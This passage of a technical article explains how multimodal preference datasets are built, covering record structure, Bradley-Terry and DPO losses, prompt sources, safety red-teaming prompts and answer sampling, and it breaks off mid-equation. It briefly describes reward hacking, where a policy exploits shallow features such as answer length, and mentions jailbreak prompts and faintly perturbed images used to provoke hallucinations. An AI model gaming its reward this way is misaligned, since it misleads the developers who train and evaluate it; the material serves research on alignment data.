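# Building preference datasets for multimodal models: prompts, candidate answers, and human and AI labels

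## What a multimodal preference dataset contains and how it is used

Each record in a multimodal preference dataset contains an image (or a video or sound clip), a question about it, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. Developers use these records to train multimodal models, which take in or produce more than text. Usually, the model takes in an image and responds in text.

The *IC VCO Dataset* is a public training set from researchers at the phone maker OPPO and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). One record pairs a photograph with the question "What cooking thing is on the table?" and two answers. The answer labeled as chosen begins "There is a blue pot or container on the table", and the one labeled as rejected begins "There is a blue pot or container and a wok on the table". The photograph contains no wok, so the rejected answer includes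 a hallucination, the field's word for a statement that the image does not support.

Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, break such a record into three parts: a prompt (the image together with the text), a chosen response and a rejected response. A record needs at least these three parts. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, note that the judgement can also be a ranking of several answers, a numerical score, or a written critique explaining why one output is better. The wok record also stores the character positions at which the two answers differ, and a second image. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, describe how that image is made. One model writes an editing instruction, and an image editor applies it to the photograph while leaving the rest of the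 scene unchanged. The labels flip for the edited copy, so the wok answer becomes the right one. They made 19,453 such samples, a little over half about attributes such as colour and most of the others about whether an object exists.

To create records, dataset makers choose images and questions, obtain candidate answers (answers that nobody has judged yet), decide which is better, and discard faulty pairs. The order can vary. For the wok record, the makers had the good answer before the bad one existed.

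### After pretraining and instruction tuning

Preference training is usually the last of three stages in training a multimodal model, according to *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to connect images or sound with language from captioned images or transcribed speech. Instruction tuning then uses example dialogues to teach it to answer questions in the form a user expects.

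The last stage is needed because the dialogues show the model only good answers. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) blames hallucination partly on this, since a model that has only copied good answers gets no signal about where a sensible guess becomes a false statement. For example, streets usually have people in them, and several models, given a picture of a street, would report a person whether or not one was there. A pair whose rejected answer contains the imaginary person provides that signal.

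The first datasets of this kind, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V in 2023, aimed to reduce hallucination. Human checkers at the time found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of the answers from even the most advanced model, GPT-4V. By 2025, Yu, Zhang and colleagues listed conversation, safety and reasoning among the aims of such datasets. An and colleagues add generated images, video and speech, and the actions of software agents, to that list.

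### From a label to a loss

A label that ranks one answer above another is not yet something a network can train on. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, its reward, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}} + e^{r_{\text{rejected}}}} = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

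Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward model is a network that learns to produce the scores. Developers often start from the instruction-tuned model and add a layer that outputs a single number, then train it to make this loss small, averaged over all pairs:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

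Suppose the reward model scores the pot answer 1 point above the wok answer. Then $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, so the model predicts that the pot answer wins 73% of the time, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores them equally, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the pot answer 1 point below the wok answer, the prediction is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Adding 100 to both scores does not change the prediction or the loss, so training with this loss does not make scores comparable across prompts.

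Once developers have a reward model, they can use it for reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the model they want to improve, writes answers, and the reward model scores them. Training then shifts the policy towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from where it started, because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to the ones it was trained on.

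Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. For any reward $r$, the policy that best trades reward against drift has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It is the starting model, tilted towards high-reward answers, with $Z(x)$ rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

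$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

and then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the DPO loss, which for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $h$ compares the policy with the starting model:

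$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training makes the average of this loss over the whole dataset as small as it can.

The prompt $x$ is the image and question, $y_w$ is the chosen answer ("w" for winner), and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The policy, with its current weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the instruction-tuned model that training starts from. So $h(y)$ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training started, and $\beta$ times that change serves as the reward.

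At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so $h$ is zero for both answers and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the pot answer and halves that of the wok answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value in RLHF-V, the gap is $0.5 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) = 0.69$ and the predicted preference for the pot answer is 67%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same change in probabilities gives only 53%, so with a small $\beta$ the policy can move much further from the reference before the loss becomes small.

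Each update pushes up the probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, with more force on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Deng and colleagues, like several groups before them, add a term that discourages this.

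Some methods keep the answer fixed and swap the image, which creates a problem that text-only work doesn't have. For example, the pot answer with the real photograph counts as chosen, and the same answer with the wok photograph counts as rejected. Because the two halves of the pair have different prompts, the $Z$ terms no longer cancel, and they leave a ratio that can't be computed. Earlier methods drop this ratio. Deng and colleagues object that it shifts the target by a different, uncontrolled amount for each sample. They instead put both images into one prompt, along with an instruction to answer from the first or the second, so that both halves share a prompt again. The algebra supports their objection but can't show how much the ratio affects results in practice, and they acknowledge that swapping images does help models use the image.

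### Ranked and constructed pairs, on-policy and off-policy answers

Ranking means collecting existing answers and having a human or AI judge decide which is better. Construction means editing one answer to make the other, so the label depends on whether the edit improved or worsened the answer. Amirloo and colleagues sorted published datasets by this distinction. LLaVA-RLHF uses human judges to rank answers, and VLFeedback uses GPT-4V. RLHF-V constructs the better answer by having people correct a flawed one. POVID constructs the worse answer by treating an existing answer as correct and prompting GPT-4V to add mistakes to it. The wok answer was also made by construction.

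An answer is on-policy if it comes from the policy being trained, and off-policy if it comes from another model, a person or an edit. Strictly speaking, even a model's own answers stop being on-policy once training changes its weights, and Amirloo and colleagues count this drift as a drawback of any dataset collected in advance. Online methods avoid it by sampling new answers during training and having a judge label them immediately. In practice, people use the term more loosely. *VIBE* (2026), which describes an image-editing model, applies "on-policy" to a stored set of pairs that its own fine-tuned model generated before preference training began.

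A single preference pair can contain both output from the model being trained and text from another source. In RLHF-V, the rejected answers came from Muffin, the model the researchers went on to train, and the chosen answers are the same texts after a person corrected them. If the model that wrote a dataset's answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers, which brings it closer to the text it will score.

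### What a pair teaches

The purpose of the wok pair is to teach a model not to invent woks. Nothing in either loss singles that out. Yu, Yao and colleagues make the problem explicit by writing the difference between a preferred and an inferior answer as a sum:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour that people prefer, such as being truthful or helpful. $Y_s$ is the shallow features that correlate with preferred answers in the data but aren't the reason people prefer them. $Y_n$ is variation in how the same thing is worded.

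In the wok record, $Y_p$ is easy to find because one answer names an object that is not there. The answers also differ in length, at 114 and 145 characters. The pot answer is one sentence and the wok answer is two. There is also an unimportant difference in wording, as one calls the pot "a cooking thing" and the other has "cooking items".

DPO trains on all of it. The log-probability of an answer is a sum with one term for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

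$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The two answers open with the same seven words, so those terms cancel in the subtraction. Every later token affects the loss. Training lowers the probability of "wok" and, with the same weight, the probability of the remark about Asian cuisines and the phrase about both objects being cooking items. It raises the probability of "which is a cooking thing". A reward model doesn't separate these parts either. It gives the whole answer one number, and any feature that helps predict the label will lower its loss.

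Whether a record's difference in length belongs to $Y_s$ or to $Y_n$ depends on the rest of the dataset. If short and long answers win equally often, length is noise and its effect mostly averages out. If the shorter answer wins in 80% of pairs, a reward model could ignore the image and always score the shorter answer 1.39 points higher. It would then give the shorter answer an 80% chance of winning each pair, and its average loss would be 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Length would then be a shortcut, a feature that tends to mark the chosen answer without making it better.

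The *IC VCO Dataset* shows how answer length could become linked to preference. Adding an object to a picture tends to lengthen the answer that mentions it. In a record about a kitchen, the rejected answer adds a dishwasher and has 67 characters, while the chosen answer has 44. In one about the weather, the rejected answer adds snow and has 129 characters, while the chosen answer has 71. In other records the rejected answer is shorter, so whether a model can benefit from relying on length depends on the balance across the whole dataset.

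Evidence suggests that real preference labels carry these patterns, though the clearest evidence comes from text. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences over text answers, for predictive features. In the benchmark's Focus subset, nine of the ten most predictive features concerned properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. For multimodal reward models, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that a model can score well on a benchmark and still be biased towards answers of a certain length.

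Whether a feature belongs in $Y_p$ or $Y_s$ depends on what the dataset is for, and the decomposition cannot settle that. In the safety subset of RewardBench 2, for example, apologetic refusals predicted the label with perfect precision. Declining a dangerous request may be exactly what a dataset's makers want, while the apology is probably just how refusals tend to sound. Yu, Yao and colleagues do not try to measure the three parts, but the distinction is useful because the two unwanted parts do different kinds of damage. Fitting $Y_s$ leads to reward hacking, where the policy gains reward by exploiting the shallow feature, for instance by giving shorter answers instead of more accurate ones. $Y_n$ does not push the model in any particular direction, but it obscures the signal, so the model needs more pairs to learn the same thing.

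Their remedy is to have annotators rewrite only the segments that are wrong, so that the chosen and rejected answers are otherwise nearly identical and differ in little that could make up $Y_s$ or $Y_n$. They also changed the loss to give tokens in the corrected segments five times the weight of the others. When they trained on the same corrected pairs with ordinary DPO, 57.5% of answers in a 146-item human evaluation contained a hallucination, compared with 55.5% with the extra weight. The difference is about three answers, so the weighting helped little once the pairs were corrected.

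## Where the images and prompts come from

Most makers of preference datasets neither take photographs nor write questions. They reuse datasets that other groups built to train or test models, and put their own effort into the answers and labels. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, assembled 82,385 prompts about 67,000 images from ten such sets. Their counts show how uneven the result can be:

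| Kind of prompt | Source sets | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote from text descriptions of images | SVIT, LLaVA | 42,437 | 51.5% |
| Complex or deliberately misleading questions | LRV, ComVint | 14,741 | 17.9% |
| Text-heavy images such as documents and logos | LLaVAR | 13,770 | 16.7% |
| Medical and biomedical images | LLaVA-Med, PMC-VQA | 8,225 | 10.0% |
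| Attempts to draw unsafe answers | RTVLM | 2,127 | 2.6% |
| Academic tasks | M3IT | 687 | 0.8% |
| Decisions for robots and similar agents | PCA-EVAL | 398 | 0.5% |

### Questions written from captions

The LLaVA set in the first row is LLaVA-Instruct, released in 2023. Its makers wanted GPT-4 to write conversations about images, but the version then open to researchers could read only text, so they needed images that already had good descriptions. They used COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs from the website Flickr. People had written about five captions for each photograph and marked the position of any object from 80 kinds, such as dogs, cups and buses. GPT-4 could read the captions and positions, then write a question and an answer as though it had looked at the picture.

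The same labels make COCO convenient for work on hallucination, because a program can compare the objects an answer mentions with those listed for the photograph. CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention objects that are not in the image, works this way. The survey by Yu and colleagues lists the data sources of public preference sets, and several of the hallucination sets use COCO photographs, either directly or through other datasets. LLaVA-RLHF and SIMA use LLaVA-Instruct, M-HalDetect uses COCO directly, and HA-DPO uses Visual Genome, which labels photographs that are also in COCO in more detail.

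GPT-4 could write questions only about what the captions and labels mentioned. A question about the lettering on a shop front, for example, could appear only if a caption writer had quoted it. Prompts written this way therefore lean towards large, common objects, and a preference dataset built on them covers little small print or background detail.

### Exam questions, documents and generated images

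Academic question sets fill some of that gap, and they usually come with a reference answer. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), which describes a way to train multimodal reward models, takes its non-safety prompts from 16 of them. Six cover general visual questions, charts, maps and infographics. The other ten cover science and mathematics, and half of those are geometry sets. It prompts its AI judge to compare each response with a standard human answer, which is much easier for the size of an angle than for a description of a picture. The drawback is limited variety, since people rarely phrase their requests to an assistant like geometry exam questions.

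Documents, charts and medical scans require still other skills. An and colleagues point out that to answer a question about a chart, a model must work out how the visual elements relate and then reason or calculate with them. Recognising that the picture is a bar chart is not enough. Text-heavy and medical images together make up more than a quarter of VLFeedback.

Some dataset makers create their own images. Yu and colleagues describe PDS-DPO, in which the image generator Stable Diffusion produced the pictures, a reward model scored them, and only the highest-rated ones went into preference training. MIA-DPO combined unrelated photographs into grids, sequences and picture-in-picture layouts, which turned ordinary single-image data into questions about several images at once. Generation can supply scenes that nobody has photographed. But an image generator sometimes leaves out part of what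 its prompt describes, so a question written from that prompt, like one written from a caption, may be about something missing from the image.

### Questions from people using the models

Another approach is to let users supply their own images. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where people could upload an image, put a question to two models side by side and vote for the better answer. Each vote for a winner supplies a prompt, two candidate answers and a label without a paid annotator. Users cast 8,076 votes over 102 days. They picked a winner in 5,771, called a tie in 979 and judged both answers bad in 1,326, so 29% of the votes gave no preference pair.

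In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) did the same on a larger scale through Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. They released 30,000 conversations with votes and 200,000 without, all from February to September 2024. These prompts are very different from those in LLaVA-Instruct. Most require the model to read text in the image, and many involve homework problems, diagrams or requests for code. People also asked models to explain jokes and identify paintings.

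In VisionArena, conversations with a single model contain more homework and diagrams, while side-by-side comparisons contain more captioning, humour and creative writing. Chou and colleagues suspect that people used the single-model mode to get free access to expensive commercial models for their daily work. Preference pairs come only from the side-by-side comparisons, where users vote, so practical questions are underrepresented in the preference data. Those questions also yield fewer usable pairs, because users judged both answers bad in 31% of homework comparisons but only 11% of captioning comparisons.

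The kind of question also affects how much users' votes depend on style. Chou and colleagues added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model and estimated how much each one influenced users' choices. The effect of length was more than twice as large for captioning as for homework (0.46 versus 0.19). They suggest that most models can describe a picture adequately, so users choose based on style instead. A dataset with many captioning prompts is therefore more likely to teach a model to use length as a shortcut, even if everyone labels carefully.

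The votes are reasonably good. On 100 comparisons that three experts also judged, users agreed with experts 72% of the time when neither called a tie, and the experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. Lu and colleagues found 72.5% agreement between users and two experts.

Prompts collected through open websites can also be repetitive. Chou and colleagues found many duplicates in WildVision, including clusters of prompts about rice leaf disease and clusters asking for detailed descriptions of cartoon dogs. By their count, WildVision's chat logs contain about 33 distinct images per 100 conversations, compared with 62 in VisionArena's. A cluster like the one about rice leaves could come from one person running the same job many times, though nobody has shown that.

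The nearest evidence on whether real users' prompts train better models comes from instruction tuning. Chou and colleagues trained the same 11-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 VisionArena conversations and, separately, on 100,000 LLaVA-Instruct samples. The VisionArena version scored 43.0% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, and the LLaVA-Instruct version scored 27.9%. On WildVision's benchmark of user prompts, the scores were 56.9 and 10.4. But the VisionArena answers came from stronger and newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the answers may account for some or all of the difference. WildVision's prompts also come from a website very similar to VisionArena's, which favours the model trained on VisionArena.

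### How MM-RLHF cut 10 million samples to 29,997 prompts

A large pool of prompts still has to be narrowed down if people will label the answers by hand. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes its selection process in enough detail to follow.

The image questions came from five sources, including VLFeedback, LLaVA-RLHF and the training data of the LLaVA-OneVision model. Splitting conversations with several turns into single questions left more than 10 million samples. These fell into three types: multiple-choice questions, other questions that GPT-4o answered in more than 128 characters ("long"), and those it answered in fewer ("short").

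The pool was 83.7% short questions, 12.2% long ones and 4.1% multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues set a target ratio of 4:5:1 for long, short and multiple choice, which made a long question about five and a half times as likely to be kept as a short one. The ratio reflects a judgement about what to train the model on, since long answers give it the most room to describe, explain and hallucinate.

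Zhang and colleagues next spread the selection over different kinds of picture. They ran every image through CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. The researchers used these lists to group the images into 100 clusters, then drew samples at random from each cluster. For videos, they used the first frame. If one cluster held a million street scenes and another held 10,000 circuit diagrams, a plain random sample would contain about 100 street scenes for every circuit diagram, whereas drawing the same number from each cluster would give equal numbers of both.

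They did not try to remove duplicate questions. A question such as "How many people are there?" can have different answers and lead to different mistakes when asked about different photographs, so deleting the repeats would lose useful examples. In a text-only dataset, the repeats would be redundant.

The result was 9,575 long, 12,063 short and 2,125 multiple-choice image prompts. Adding 4,235 video prompts and 1,999 safety prompts, neither of which went through the 4:5:1 adjustment, brought the total to 29,997.

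Clustering can balance a dataset only across the image differences that CLIP captures. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the finished dataset and tested each on three benchmarks of high-resolution or real-world images. Seven of the nine scores fell slightly. The largest model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, fell from 48.4% to 47.0% on the English half of MME-RealWorld, a test with very large images. It improved on most other tests, and its win rate on WildVision's benchmark rose from 15.2% to 37.2%.

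Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is their choice of images. The dataset has few very high-resolution pictures, and they selected images by similarity, which ignores resolution. The version of CLIP they used supports this explanation, because it shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it, so a sharp aerial photograph and a blurry one would land in the same cluster. But they did not test the explanation by adding high-resolution images and training again. They also kept the part of the model that processes images frozen during training, which could limit gains in fine detail, though the model still gained 7 points on a test of reading text in images.

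According to Yu and colleagues, OmniAlign-V filtered images by complexity and by the number of meaningful objects in them. That would favour a picture of a crowded market over one of a single apple on a table. The clustering in MM-RLHF does not favour complex images.

### Prompts meant to draw unsafe answers

Ordinary prompts rarely lead a model to say anything dangerous, so safety data needs prompts that do. Dataset makers call the use of such prompts red-teaming, after the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The harm may be in the question, in the picture, in text hidden inside the picture, or only in the combination of question and picture. An and colleagues note that a preference dataset for safety has to cover these cases and still reward helpful answers to harmless requests.

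The best-known public set is SPA-VL. It starts from a list of harms, six broad domains divided into 53 narrower kinds, and includes images and questions gathered for each kind. *DT2IT-MRM* takes all of its safety prompts from SPA-VL. Safe RLHF-V also covers harmful requests by category, and it collects separate judgements of helpfulness and safety for each pair of answers. With a single label, annotators would have to decide whether the safety of a flat refusal matters more than its unhelpfulness.

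Most of MM-RLHF's safety prompts come from VLGuard, an existing set with over 2,000 harmful samples, or from two collections that Zhang and colleagues built. One has 850 prompts about jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals), privacy and discrimination, hacking, violence, and self-injury. They took its images from existing sets, including CelebA's celebrity photographs, and generated the questions with VLGuard's templates. The other has 500 images with changes too faint for people to notice, with no pixel value altered by more than 8 steps out of 255. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand that each altered image made LLaVA-OneVision-7B describe things that were not there. They paired each image with one of ten rewordings of "Please describe this image".

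The share of red-teaming prompts in a dataset can determine whether a model learns from them. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on all of VLFeedback, its safety scores barely changed, which they attributed to red-teaming prompts making up only 2.6% of the dataset. They then trained the same starting model on those prompts alone, and its average safety score rose from 5.71 to 7.19. More than half of the gain came from resistance to jailbreaks, where the score rose from 2.14 to 5.31. The narrow training did not lower the model's score on a general perception test, which rose slightly from 1439 to 1451.

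The training prompts and the test questions both come from RTVLM, a red-teaming benchmark. Li and colleagues used only its training split, which excludes the test questions but covers the same four kinds of attack. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the mix of training prompts matters, but weaker evidence that the model became safe in general.

It also doesn't show how large the safety share has to be. Safety prompts make up only 6.7% of the total in MM-RLHF, but when Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the whole dataset, its average rate of unsafe behaviour across six tests fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. The two tests with the largest falls come from VLGuard, which also supplied some of the training prompts. Without them, the average still falls by about half, from 25.2% to 12.1%. The model, labels and training method all differ from VLFeedback's, so the two results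 don't imply a threshold between 2.6% and 6.7%. The 500 training examples of disturbed images didn't help against targeted image disturbances, where the attack's success rate rose from 37% to 40%.

### Faults that come in with the prompts

Some questions in the source data have no right answer. Zhang and colleagues found multiple-choice questions whose options conflict with the question, and a geometry problem that asks for the length of a side without giving enough information to find it. They trace such faults to the models that wrote or annotated the data. Two of the four answering models tried to solve the geometry problem anyway. The human annotators pointed out the missing information, but GPT-4o ranked one of the wrong solutions first. A preference pair with GPT-4o's label trains a model to answer questions that can't be answered.

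Misleading questions can also be useful if the chosen answer points out the false premise. ComVint, one of the sources of VLFeedback, includes such questions on purpose.

Reusing prompts can spread a faulty question to later datasets. Li and colleagues took prompts from LLaVA-Instruct for VLFeedback, and Zhang and colleagues took prompts from VLFeedback for MM-RLHF. *Learning What Matters* (2026), a paper on reward models, pools about 414,200 preference samples from seven datasets, including both VLFeedback and MM-RLHF. One bad question from 2023 could appear in this pool more than once, with different answers each time. A filter for consistency with several models leaves about 321,000 samples. It can remove a disputed label, but it may keep a bad question if all the models misread it in the same way.

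Reuse also makes it easier for test images to end up in training data. To check for this, Chou and colleagues compared the wording of VisionArena's questions with that of four benchmarks. They found close matches for 0.4% of MMMU and 1.3% of its harder version, and none for the other two. But they did not compare images, so the check would miss an exam question that a user photographed and sent with the words "solve this". This matters because VisionArena has many homework problems. About 15% of its conversations without votes use pictures from a "random image" button, which draws on existing datasets such as DocVQA and TextVQA. Both are also standard benchmarks, and neither was among the four checked. Chou and colleagues left these pictures out of the part with votes.

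COCO's 2017 release splits the same photographs differently from its 2014 release, so about 35,000 images from the 2014 validation set are in the 2017 training set. POPE, a common hallucination test, uses images from the 2014 validation set. A team that trains on the 2017 images and tests on POPE may therefore be testing the model on images it was trained on, even though the team followed the official split. Comparing the images or their COCO identification numbers would reveal the overlap.

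Permission to use the photographs is incomplete. VisionArena's users accept terms that let the site store and release their conversations, but the person who uploads a picture may not have taken it or be in it. Before release, Chou and colleagues used automatic detection to remove images with faces or identifying details. They warn that the detectors miss some, and ask anyone who finds such an image to report it. Removing an image later does not delete copies in other datasets, and *Learning What Matters* already includes VisionArena in its pool. Removing images with faces also leaves the dataset with few ordinary questions about people. The photographers whose pictures are in COCO kept their copyright and chose among several Creative Commons licences, some of which forbid commercial use. They chose the licences years before anyone trained chatbots on the pictures, and the people in the photographs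 had no say.

Geographic coverage is narrow and hard to measure. VisionArena requires no registration, so Chou and colleagues had to use languages and topics to infer where users lived and what they did. They concluded that most were probably in North America, Europe and East Asia and worked in technical fields. The dataset includes 138 languages, but many have too few examples to rank models reliably. Medical questions, maps and satellite images, and help for people with poor eyesight are also scarce. Sampling evenly across clusters of images, as Zhang and colleagues did, cannot add places missing from the pool. It may not balance the places that are included either, since a kitchen in Lagos may well land in the same cluster as a kitchen in Ohio.

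## How candidate answers are sampled from models

Dataset makers need at least two answers to each prompt. They decide which models will answer, how many answers to sample, how much randomness to allow, and which of the resulting pairs to train on. These choices come before any labelling and limit what a model can learn from the labels, because a judge can only choose among the sampled answers.

### Which models answer

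For VLFeedback, Li and colleagues had at least four models answer each prompt, picked at random from a pool of 12 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4V. GPT-4V, which also did the scoring, gave its own answers an average of 4.70 out of 5 and those of the weakest model, MMICL, 2.35. Such wide gaps in quality make the better answer easy to spot. But models also differ in length, layout and phrasing, so in a pair from two different models, the better answer often also has a recognisable style.

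An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that preference training can do harm when the chosen answer always comes from the same model. They ignored the scores and always marked GPT-4V's answer as chosen and another model's as rejected. GPT-4V had a high average score, so most of these labels were probably right. But training Qwen-VL-Chat on the pairs with DPO lowered its score on a general perception test from 1439 to 1210, while training on pairs labelled by score raised it to 1540. Training the model to imitate GPT-4V's answers raised it to 1583, so the answers themselves were not the problem. A likely explanation is that when one model's answer is always chosen, the policy can reduce the loss by learning that model's writing style, without using the image. Some of the fixed labels must also have been wrong, which may have contributed to the drop.

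For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues sampled answers only from leading models of 2024. Qwen2-VL-72B, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the image and safety prompts. GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-Video-72B answered the video prompts. Strong models give better answers to learn from, but their answers are also closer in quality, which makes labelling harder because two long answers may differ only in a few small details.

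The alternative is to draw every answer from one model. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept the prompt and sampling settings fixed and changed only the random seed. Both answers in a pair then come from the same distribution, so style is unlikely to predict the label. *MiniCPM-V* (2024), which describes a model trained with this method, gives the same reason for not mixing answers from different models.

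Yu and colleagues tested the idea on the prompts of the older RLHF-V dataset, with LLaVA 1.5-7B as the policy. Before preference training, 54.5% of its image descriptions mentioned an object that was not there. Training on pairs of its own samples lowered this to 10.1%. They then replaced the chosen answers with RLHF-V's human-corrected texts and kept the rejected ones. The new chosen answers were more accurate, but training with them lowered the rate only to 25.7%, not much better than the 28.5% from the original RLHF-V pairs.

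Yu and colleagues suspect that the human texts introduced shallow patterns. In the altered pairs, every chosen answer came from RLHF-V and every rejected one from LLaVA 1.5, so a policy could predict every label by recognising the source. Another possible explanation is that DPO struggles to teach answers the policy would rarely write. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the swap changed both the style of the chosen answers and how likely the policy was to write them.

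Amirloo and colleagues, at Apple, point out that even answers sampled from one model can differ more than slightly when the temperature is high. For example, one description of a kitchen may focus on the stove and another on the view from the window.

The chosen answers don't have to come from a very strong model. Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6-7B on two sets of 5,000 pairs, one with chosen answers from GPT-4V and one with chosen answers from LLaVA 1.5-7B, which is generally weaker than the model they were training. In both sets, GPT-4 made the rejected answer by adding errors to the chosen one. Training on LLaVA 1.5-7B's answers gave a better result on LLaVABench-in-the-Wild, a test of open-ended questions (88.6 versus 86.8), and about the same result on a hallucination test. However, these answers were better than LLaVA 1.5-7B's usual ones, because each had ranked first among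 the answers to its prompt.

### How many answers, and how much randomness

A set of $k$ answers contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give six pairs and ten give 45. Each group of $g$ answers tied on the same score removes $g(g-1)/2$ pairs. If two of four answers tie, five pairs remain, and if all four tie, none remain.

VLFeedback has 399,400 pairs, fewer than the roughly 494,000 it would have with six pairs for each of its 82,385 prompts. If every prompt had exactly four answers, ties removed about a fifth of the possible pairs. MM-RLHF has 25,762 prompts with four answers and 4,235 with three, which allow at most about 167,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues report more than 120,000.

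The 45 pairs from ten answers still contain only ten texts, so they hold much less information than 45 separate pairs would. The main reason to draw more answers is to catch the model being both right and wrong. If each answer has a probability $p$ of containing a particular error, then the chance that $k$ independent samples include at least one answer with the error and one without it is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

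For an error that appears 10% of the time, this is 34% with four samples and 65% with ten.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, changes $p$ itself. A model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word (strictly, the next token) from a list of probabilities. With temperature $T$, it draws from adjusted probabilities instead:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

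Suppose a model writes "pot" 90% of the time and "wok" 10% of the time at temperature $T=1$, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. At $T=0.5$, the chance of "wok" drops to 1.2%, and ten samples include both words only 12% of the time. At $T=2$, it rises to 25%, and ten samples include both 94% of the time. As $T$ approaches zero, the model gives the same answer every time, so there are no different answers to compare.

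*MiniCPM-V* draws ten answers per prompt at high temperature. This makes the model produce words it would hardly ever use in normal operation, so some of the errors in the pairs may be ones that no user would have seen. In VLFeedback, Li and colleagues left each model at its developers' own settings. That keeps the answers typical of each model, but the amount of randomness differs between models.

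Sampling more answers takes longer, because each one needs a label. RLAIF-V's 7-billion-parameter model was trained in four rounds of 4,000 prompts each. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, collecting and labelling the answers took 48 hours and training took six.

### Which pairs to keep

Suppose a judge ranks four answers A, B, C and D, from best to worst. One could train on A against D alone, on neighbours such as B and C, or on all six pairs. At the first step of DPO every pair has the same weight, so the updates simply add up. With all six pairs, the total is

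$$3\nabla\log\pi(A) + \nabla\log\pi(B) - \nabla\log\pi(C) - 3\nabla\log\pi(D)$$

Training on all the pairs therefore still pushes the model hardest towards the best answer, A, and away from the worst, D. It also pushes the model slightly towards the second-best answer, B, even if B contains a hallucination. Training only on A and D avoids this but loses the comparison between B and C, which may differ in a single detail.

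Zhang and colleagues train on every pair of answers that differ in rank, and criticise the common practice of training only on the hardest pairs. They give more weight to pairs with a larger quality gap. Their ablations test the weighting but not the choice of pairs, so they support using every pair mostly with argument rather than experiments.

For each prompt in RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues randomly kept at most two pairs of answers with unequal scores, and found that this reduced performance only slightly. The cap also stops a prompt that yields 40 usable pairs from counting 40 times as much in training as a prompt that yields one. They also dropped pairs with very short chosen answers until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differed by no more than a word. Their scores are based on the number of false claims, so they would otherwise favour answers that say little.

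Prompts whose answers are tied in quality can be kept instead of dropped. In MM-RLHF, when all the answers to a prompt were equally poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were equally good, they added errors to make a rejected one. This keeps the hardest and easiest prompts in the dataset, but some of the answers are then written or altered by people rather than sampled from a model.

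### Why unlikely answers teach the policy little

The update that DPO makes for one pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

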